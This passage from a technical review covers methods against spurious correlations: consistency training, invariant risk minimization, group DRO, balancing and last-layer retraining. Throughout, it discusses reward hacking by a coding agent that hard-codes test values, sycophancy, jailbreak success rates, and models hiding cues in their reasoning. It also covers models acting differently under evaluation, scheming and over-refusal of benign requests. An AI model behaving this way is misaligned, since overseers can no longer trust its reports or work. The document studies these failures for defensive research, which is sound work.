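E ‖h_θ(cued prompt) − h_original(clean prompt)‖²

The average covers all layers, but only the text that the two prompts share at the end. Training on every position made the model's behavior diverge.

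The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Resisted suggestion: untrained | ACT | BCT | Jailbreak succeeded: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
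| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

BCT and ACT did about equally well on sycophancy, and BCT did much better on jailbreaks. But BCT made Gemini more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. On one set of these, Gemini answered 98.1% before training, 73.1% after BCT and 95.2% after ACT. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary training examples of such requests would fix this.

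BCT fine-tunes on answers recorded before training, which may teach a model the wording of those answers more than the principle. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead have the model generate its own answers to the cued prompt throughout training. A frozen copy of the model, given only the clean prompt, assigns a probability to each token of the answer, and training moves the model's probabilities closer to the copy's. Across three models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for fine-tuning on recorded answers. The new method also largely avoided fine-tuning's damage to other abilities, which in one case was a 28-point drop on a mathematics benchmark.

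### Ignoring a cue and hiding it

In BCT, the model writes the recorded answer without seeing the cue, so the answer never mentions it. Fine-tuning on that answer therefore discourages the model from mentioning the cue as well as from following it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. When the cue still changed their answers, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned it much less often after BCT than before.

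Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning and constrains only the final answer. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without it. If p is the rate at which it picks the suggested answer with the cue and p_ref the rate without it, each cued response earns

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where T is 1 if that response picks the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The reasoning before the answer has no effect on the reward.

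BCT reduced cue-following more than RMCT did on the type of cue used in training. On five other types, RMCT did as well as BCT on Llama and better on GPT-OSS, and it did not significantly reduce mentions of the cue on any of the five. RMCT did reduce mentions of the trained cue on GPT-OSS, so leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect the reasoning. RMCT needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses to each.

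Neither method teaches a model when to use a cue. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four forms of consistency training: BCT, ACT, RMCT and a method from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that matches attention patterns. On questions that a model got wrong without a hint, hints naming the correct answer lost about as much influence after training as hints naming another wrong answer. That makes sense, since a model can satisfy all four training objectives by ignoring the hint. Making BCT's targets depend on whether the hint was correct mostly just weakened the training.

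The training's effect also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question, and each method removed 80% to 100% of the harmful cue-following when test cues did too. When test cues came after the answer options, ACT and the attention method removed only 14% to 28%. Varying the cue's position during training helped BCT with cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

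Gupta and colleagues also examined a small group of attention heads that carry the cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they had without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, much as it did before training. Consistency training had apparently weakened this mechanism without removing it.

### With and without a mention of the grader

Developers could apply consistency training to the coding agent by giving it the calendar task twice, once with the sentence "Your solution will be graded by the visible tests" and once without. If the agent hard-codes the expected values in 40% of attempts with the sentence and 5% without, RMCT would push the 40% rate toward 5%.

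If it hard-codes them in 20% of attempts either way, p equals p_ref and every response earns zero. The agent is already consistent, so training gives it no incentive to change. BCT could be worse, because a fifth of the recorded solutions would be hard-coded and fine-tuning would teach the agent to reproduce them. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only requests that the model refused in their clean form. The equivalent for code is to discard solutions that don't work, which requires the same sort of trusted check as a decorrelated episode.

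In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied what happens when the shared behavior is already bad. They fine-tuned 108 open models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. On average, ACT and BCT cut reward hacking by 55.2 and 48.5 percentage points. But they raised sycophancy by 18.8 and 10.0 points, though the effect of BCT varied widely between runs. Africa and Mani explain the contrast with Irpan and colleagues' results by noting that their own sycophantic models often misbehaved on the clean prompts too, so training copied the misbehavior.

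The drop in reward hacking is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a capable agent. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle habits and strengthens coherent ones. Their reward-hacking models had learned a few tricks, such as hard-coding tests, and their outputs varied much more than those of the sycophantic models. In exploratory runs on 70-billion-parameter models, which did not include ACT or BCT, consistency training sometimes increased reward hacking. If an agent pursued the grader's approval in every task, that habit would presumably be coherent. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims, but they expect it to be coherent too.

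Such an agent might also assume there is a grader even when the prompt doesn't mention one, as a commenter on the forum post *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* suggests about evaluations. A model that assumes every training prompt is a test already behaves the same on all of them, so consistency training can't affect what it does when it believes nobody is testing it. Another commenter objects to training a model to reason as if it had not seen an evaluation notice, because the notice is true and the model would learn to conceal what it knows. The results on BCT make that a reasonable worry.

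Developers can also target the model's internal representation of whether it is under evaluation. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained models so that a simple classifier reading their activations could not easily distinguish evaluation from deployment. This reduced several kinds of misbehavior that depended on the distinction. But the classifier could sometimes still distinguish the two after the misbehavior had gone, and increasing the training pressure sometimes brought the misbehavior back, so the method can't rule it out.

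In every version, the designer has to name the irrelevant factor in advance, which editing the film reviews did not require. Consistency training covers only the cues that somebody thought to insert, and sometimes only where they inserted them. Designers also have to decide which prompt produces the behavior they want. If an agent is careful when the prompt mentions a grader and careless otherwise, using the prompt without a grader as the reference would teach it to be careless in both cases.

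The grader is also hard to call irrelevant, since a failing test usually points to a real bug. Gupta and colleagues cite a study that trained models by reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time, and rewarded correct answers whether or not the hint was right. Those models kept their performance when the hint was right. The equivalent for the coding agent is to mix decorrelated episodes with ones whose tests are valid.

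## Keeping only what predicts equally well in every training environment

The penalties and consistency training described so far require a designer to name the factor the model should ignore. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires only that the training data come in groups, called environments, such as photographs grouped by country. It keeps features that predict the right answer the same way in every environment and drops those whose usefulness varies.

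Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, using the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pastures, compared with 90% in another. Pasture is a good clue in both countries but more reliable in one than the other, while cows have the same shape in both. Developers usually pool and shuffle data from different sources before training, which removes the evidence that pasture's reliability varies.

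### The objective and its practical version

IRM splits a model in two. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment *e*, the objective is

minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: w minimizes R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The first line is ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization. The second line requires *w* to be the best possible classifier in each environment separately, given the features from Φ. If those features include the pasture, the best classifier for one country gives the pasture more weight than the best classifier for the other. No single *w* is then best in both, so Φ has to leave the pasture out. For the usual loss functions, this requirement means that examples with the same features must have the same average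 answer in every environment.

This problem has two levels, because checking the condition means solving another training problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, IRMv1:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1} R_e(w · Φ)‖² ] over Φ

Here Φ produces the prediction, and *w* is a number that multiplies it and stays fixed at 1 during training. The first term is the ordinary loss in environment *e*. The gradient in the second term measures how that loss would change if all the predictions were scaled up or down slightly. It is zero when the predictions already have the right overall strength in that environment. Squaring it penalizes predictions that are too strong as well as those that are too weak. As with the earlier penalties, λ sets the penalty's weight, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

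### Colored MNIST

The method's standard test is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so even a network that reads every digit perfectly can get only 75% right. Next they colored each image red or green to match its label, but used the wrong color for 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

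Color is right 85% of the time across the two training environments, while shape is right 75% of the time. When the two disagree, color is more likely to be right, so a network that minimizes its training error should follow color.

The two environments nevertheless contain the evidence against color, which matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A network that uses only color and predicts the average, 85%, is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. With the standard logarithmic loss, its penalty, the sum of the two squared gradients, is 0.015. A network that uses only shape can predict 75%, which is right for both environments, so it has no penalty. Before the penalty is added, its loss over both environments is higher, 1.12 compared with 0.85, so it scores better than the color network under IRMv1 only if λ is above about 19.

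The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks in percent.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75 | 75 |

IRM came within about six points of a network given no color information. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the reported IRM network was the best of many with random settings, chosen partly for its accuracy in the test environment. Developers who don't know how a correlation will change can't choose settings this way.

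### Too few environments, or too similar

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes problems with many spurious features, whereas Colored MNIST has only one. In the paper's model, the core features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the average values of the spurious features for each label differ between environments. When the model is linear and data are unlimited, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than spurious features, apart from some degenerate cases. With an equal number or fewer, it generally selects a predictor that uses spurious features.

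For instance, suppose two spurious features are equally noisy. For examples labeled +1, they average 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. For examples labeled −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature predicts the label better in one environment than in the other, but their sum averages 4 in both for examples labeled +1. A classifier can therefore use the sum and be optimal in both environments. If the features average −3 and −1 for examples labeled +1 in a new environment, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment where both features average 1 for these examples would rule out the sum, which would average only 2 there.

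Photographs may contain thousands of spurious features, and developers rarely have thousands of environments.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses the core features on inputs close to one of the training environments and otherwise makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model. Its invariance penalty is tiny, and with 100 spurious features, one version differs from the invariant predictor on fewer than 4 in a million training examples. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it nearly always matches the ordinarily trained model, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, it can be wrong on nearly every input.

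This proves that such a solution exists and does well on the objective, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the network can in effect memorize them. Still, the result weakens the case for using a low penalty as evidence that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations.

Having many environments doesn't help much if they are nearly alike. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that no amount of data can identify the core features if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. When that relation varies in enough directions, the number of examples needed falls with the square of the difference between environments, so doubling the difference cuts the number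 to a quarter. In a simulation, a sixfold increase in the difference raised the share of core features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues also show that, under an assumption about the difficulty of a related search problem, there are cases where an exhaustive search has enough data to find the core feature but no reasonably fast algorithm can find it. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. It is unclear how often real datasets are this hard.

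### When the practical penalty accepts the wrong predictor

IRMv1 can also fail even when two environments are enough to identify the right answer. Kamath and colleagues showed this with a simplified Colored MNIST in which the label, the core feature and the spurious feature each take the value +1 or −1. The core feature matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The spurious feature matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

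The table compares three predictors under squared loss. IRMv1 approaches the last one as λ grows. The first two columns of numbers give the prediction when the core feature is +1, and the predictions for −1 are the mirror image.

| Predictor | Spurious feature is +1 | Spurious feature is −1 | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
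| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant predictor | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the spurious feature more than ordinary training does because its penalty checks only the overall strength of the predictions. When both features are +1, the label averages 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second, so a prediction of 0.96 is slightly too high in both. When the spurious feature is −1, the label averages 0.38 and 0.50, so a prediction of 0.29 is too low in both. The two errors cancel exactly in each environment, so the gradient is zero. The original two-level objective, with no limit on the classifier, would reject this predictor because the average label for a given prediction differs between environments.

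Adding environments of the same sort doesn't solve the problem, because the zero-gradient condition is a linear equation in the rate at which the spurious feature matches the label. A predictor that satisfies the condition at two different rates therefore satisfies it at every rate. Among the predictors that satisfy it, IRMv1 selects the one with the lowest training loss, which here is the wrong one as long as the spurious feature matches the label more than about 72% of the time on average.

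When Kamath and colleagues trained actual networks on images colored at these rates, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training, though not worse. On the original Colored MNIST, it had a much lower test loss than ordinary training.

Random variation in the data also causes trouble. If shape gives the wrong label exactly 25% of the time in each of three environments, strict invariance leaves a useful predictor. But if the rates in the sample are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small deviations for color, the only solution under an infinitely strong penalty is to predict zero for everything. A weaker penalty allows for such deviations, but also for a spurious feature that varies only a little. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* replaces the two-level search with a game between the environments, which gave similar or better accuracy with much less variance.

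### Against well-tuned ordinary training

Most papers that proposed methods for generalizing to new environments tested them on different datasets, with different networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms under the same conditions. Its benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into environments, with one environment held out for testing in every run. The comparison required training 45,900 networks.

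No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of ordinary training and IRM for three ways of choosing settings. The Colored MNIST figures are not comparable with those above because they average over all three environments, each used in turn for testing.

| Data used to choose settings | All datasets: ordinary training | All datasets: IRM | Colored MNIST: ordinary training | Colored MNIST: IRM |
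|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Even on Colored MNIST, which IRM's inventors designed for it, IRM clearly performs best only when developers can use the test environment to choose its settings. This is expected, because a network that uses color does better on held-out examples from the training environments than one that ignores it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They attribute the strong performance of ordinary training to larger networks, varied image augmentation and careful tuning.

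DomainBed is a weaker test of how IRM handles spurious correlations than it might appear. In the six other datasets, the environments differ mainly in how the images look, for example photographs versus cartoons. The right label for a given image is probably the same in every environment, so there may be no unstable correlation for IRM to remove.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that IRM's advantage over ordinary training depends on how the environments differ. If only the mix of inputs changes, both methods converge on the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. If the label influences the spurious feature, or a hidden cause influences both, ordinary training keeps using that feature even with unlimited data. IRM gets close to the right predictor in linear and polynomial models with enough environments, but under the paper's guarantee,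 halving the remaining distance takes 16 times as many examples. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues also made three new versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better than ordinary training on the original and on the two new versions with a hidden cause, but not on the one where only the mix of inputs changed.

The broader DomainBed result has held up. A review in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes the same pattern on WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, and in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, each on its own data.

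### Text and pretrained models

IRM does much better when researchers build environments in which the shortcut varies. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They introduced shortcuts through a clue that depended on the label, a clue that shared a hidden cause with the label, and biased selection of examples. Each shortcut was somewhat more reliable in one training environment than in the other, and its correlation with the label reversed in the test.

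IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On ordinary held-out data, where the shortcuts still worked, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. IRM often helped even when the environments differed only slightly, but when they didn't differ at all, it behaved like ordinary training.

They then used real biographies, in which gender correlates with profession. People had the gender typical of their profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the correlation reversed in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

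Choosing λ, the strength of the penalty, was also difficult in a test where actors' names were a misleading clue to whether a film review was positive. With ordinary training, accuracy dropped by 18.6 points when the name suggested the wrong answer. A moderate penalty reduced this drop to 14.6 points and slightly improved overall accuracy. A penalty ten times as strong reduced it to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%.

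Grunenwald and colleagues got these results by training only a linear classifier on the output of DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they froze. A large model whose weights are all trained has more freedom to satisfy the penalty in unintended ways, much like the predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite earlier work that used the natural genres of the inference dataset MNLI as environments and found little benefit. Environments constructed to differ in a known bias worked better.

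Evidence on large pretrained models is thinner. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) examined methods that start from models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text. The methods did well on images that the pretrained model already matched to the right description and much worse on the rest, which suggests that they rely mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining had not eliminated errors caused by spurious correlations either. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best vision-language model of the time scored 37.9% on a benchmark of such errors. Cheng et al. (2026) say in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that IRM and related methods were designed mainly for classification. They knew of no version for text generators fine-tuned with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of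 added weights.

### Different graders as environments

In the imagined conversation that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, a student suggests treating reinforcement-learning episodes as environments. For the coding agent, designers could instead treat each grader as an environment. If several graders approve working programs but have different flaws, a feature that predicts approval equally well under all of them is more likely to be the one the designers want.

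Suppose the designers use IRM to train a model that predicts whether a grader will approve a solution, and they plan to use that prediction as the reward. The graders are two language models, A and B. Each has graded 200 solutions to the calendar task, along with a note the agent wrote about each one, and approved 100 of the solutions.

| Solutions | Approved by A | Approved by B |
|---|---|---|
| Program is right for every month from 1901 to 2099 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
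| Program is wrong for some of those months | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Note claims thorough testing | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Note makes no such claim | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Both graders give the note too much weight, A more than B. In the pooled data, the graders approve 70% of solutions with the claim. A model that relies on the note and predicts 70% is ten points too low for A and ten points too high for B, so IRM penalizes it. A model that relies on the program predicts 90% for both graders and receives no penalty. IRM can therefore detect this flaw even if the designers never thought about notes.

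The margin is small, however. If the note and the program's correctness are unrelated among approved solutions and among rejected ones, the data are of the kind Kamath and colleagues analyzed. With squared loss and a very large λ, IRMv1 narrowly selects the predictor that ignores the note. If B approved 75 of the 100 solutions with the claim instead of 60, the numbers would match their example of IRMv1 failing, and IRMv1 would rely on the note more than ordinary training does.

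Now suppose B is exactly as impressed by the note as A and approves 80 of 100. The note then predicts approval equally well under both graders, so IRM does not penalize a model that uses it. IRM keeps the note because the program and the note together predict approval better than the program alone. Adding ten more graders with the same flaw would not change this, and the result of Zhou and colleagues implies that unlimited data would not either.

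Graders can also share a gap in what they check. From 1901 to 2099, every year divisible by four is a leap year, but 1900 was not. If no grader tests a year outside that range, a program that treats 1900 as a leap year passes as often as a correct one. Shared flaws like this are probably common, because the same developers tend to write all the tests for a task, and language models used as judges learn from similar data.

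Flaws that differ between graders can still combine into a stable predictor of approval. If grader A gives a lot of weight to the note and a little to neat formatting, and grader B does the reverse, the note and the formatting together may predict approval equally well under both graders, like the sum of features in the earlier example. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, ruling out every such combination takes more graders than there are separate flaws.

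One grader without the shared flaw can help more than many graders with it. For example, the designers could add a trusted check that runs each program for every year and ignores the note. If solutions with the claim pass this check only half the time, the note's approval rates are 80%, 80% and 50%, a difference that IRM can use as evidence to reject the note as a predictor. The check also catches the error about February 1900.

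The agent poses a harder problem than the model that predicts approval, because it can often tell which grader it faces. The policy "do whatever this grader approves" earns reward under A, B and any other grader whose verdict sets the reward. Writing a correct program earns reward less consistently, because each grader sometimes rejects correct programs. If designers vary only the graders, nothing in an invariance method discourages reward-seeking, and the method may even favor it.

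The designers have to vary whether the visible grader's approval determines the reward to make it an unstable predictor, and decorrelated episodes do this. In the 1,000 ordinary episodes from earlier, the visible tests always agreed with the reward, and the program's correctness agreed with it 99% of the time. In decorrelated episodes, the visible tests never agree with the reward, and correctness always does if the trusted check is right. If the designers treat the two kinds of episode as separate environments, the visible tests' rate of agreement with the reward changes by 100 percentage points between them, while the rate for correctness changes by one. A strict invariance constraint would reject even that small change, so the penalty would have to be weak enough to tolerate it.

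## Giving rare counterexamples more weight

Decorrelated episodes need a trusted check, so designers will usually have far fewer of them than ordinary episodes. Researchers who train classifiers face the same shortage, because examples that break a spurious correlation are often rare. One remedy is to give those examples more weight.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training data, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background:

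| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right and all 240 mismatched birds wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show this failure, so researchers divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the lowest accuracy in any group. This worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background classifier.

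Most studies also use three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MNLI, the groups depend on whether the second sentence contains a negation word. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

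The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so ordinary training can almost ignore them. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of the group that is currently doing worst:

minimize max_g L_g(θ) over θ

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
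2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Update the network as usual, but multiply the size of the update by q_g.

Suppose the four groups start with weights of 25% and η is 0.1. If the network does badly on a waterbird on land, with a loss of 2, that group's weight rises to 28.9%. A loss of 0.1 would raise it only to 25.2%. Over many steps the weight moves to the groups with the highest losses.

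Fixed weights that make every group count equally are simpler than group DRO, but they don't adjust for how hard each group is. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy at 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for fixed weights and 91.4% for group DRO. On MNLI, fixed weights did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% versus 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

### Memorizing the exceptions

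Group DRO achieved these results only with unusually strong limits on how closely the network could fit its training data. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, on training and test images.

| Dataset and limit | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on large weights | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
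| Waterbirds, one pass through the data | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard settings | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty on large weights | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, one pass through the data | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

With standard settings, group DRO helped somewhat on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. A large network can classify every training image correctly by memorizing the 56 waterbirds on land and relying on the background for nearly all the other images. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, so its updates remain negligible even when a group is given more weight.

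With a strong penalty or a short training run, the network can't fit every training example. Ordinary training concentrates the errors in the rare group, and group DRO prevents this. For small groups, accuracy still tends to be lower on new images than on training images. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, gives small groups more weight in training. This raised the Waterbirds result under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%.

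*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorized examples inside a network. Switching off up to three of the network's channels changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points on the mismatched birds, but by only about 2 points on the others. Test accuracy on the mismatched birds stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if those channels stored particular training images. But the network correctly classified only 48% of the landbirds on water even in training, so it had not memorized most of them.

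Larger networks can memorize more of their training data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), the smallest network trained on CelebA with fixed group weights had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower.

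The paper's explanation is that training favors solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. Suppose the bird is hard to recognize in 10% of the Waterbirds images. A network that classifies by the bird has to memorize about 480 images, while one that classifies by the background has to memorize only the 240 mismatched ones. If the bird were hard to recognize in just 2% of images, the network that classifies by the bird would have to memorize only 96. Simulations supported this explanation. Larger models did worse on the rare groups when those groups were small and the spurious feature was clearer than the core feature, but better when all groups were the same size.

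Larger models do not always perform worse on the worst group. *An investigation* found that small and large networks both had high worst-group error when trained without group weights. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger models generally did no worse than smaller ones under ordinary training, and larger pretrained models often did better.

### Balancing the groups or training twice

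If training favors whatever needs the least memorization, designers can discard examples that fit the shortcut, so that relying on it requires memorizing a larger share of those that remain. Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images leaves 224, less than 5% of the data, and the background then suggests the wrong label for half of them. On CelebA, a large network trained on such a balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the data with group weights.

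*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared balancing with more complicated methods, giving each the same number of attempts at finding good settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
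| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Drawing groups equally often | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding data to balance groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Balancing did about as well as group DRO except on MNLI. Ordinary training also did far better than in earlier studies, because the researchers chose its settings, including when to stop, by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, ordinary training's mean result over the four datasets fell 15.6 points. Group labels mattered more for choosing settings than for training.

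*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), the second method in the table, is designed to find the counterexamples automatically. It first trains a network briefly, so that the network learns the shortcut but has no time to memorize exceptions. It then collects the training examples the network gets wrong and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times. On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. Replacing each error with a random image from the same group hardly changed the result, so the second network benefited from the mix of groups rather than from those particular images.

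The method still needs some group labels. When its settings were chosen by average accuracy, it reached only 62.5% on Waterbirds, worse than well-tuned ordinary training. A validation set of 119 labeled images was enough to avoid this. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the first network may also fit the training data so well that it leaves no useful errors to collect.

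Group labels that are partly wrong can still help. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a related one, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant labels, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are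 close to those of group DRO, although only the last layer was retrained.

The networks had evidently learned the core feature but given it too little weight. In a more extreme test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds without any mismatched birds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images. When a plain gray background replaced the scenery, the network used the bird instead, and its worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, almost as high as that of a network trained only on gray backgrounds.

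Part of the explanation may be that this network had already learned to recognize many kinds of objects before it saw Waterbirds. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could recover the core feature if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, a new last layer could recover the core feature in every case. A few counterexamples may therefore be enough for a network to learn a feature but too few to make the network rely on it.

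Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why the method works. Earlier studies had reported gains even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original data. When Hill and colleagues controlled the balance of both datasets, they found that retraining generally helped only if its data were better balanced than the original data. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance. Retraining the last layer therefore has no special ability to remove shortcuts, but it lets designers use balanced data after the main training, with little extra compute.

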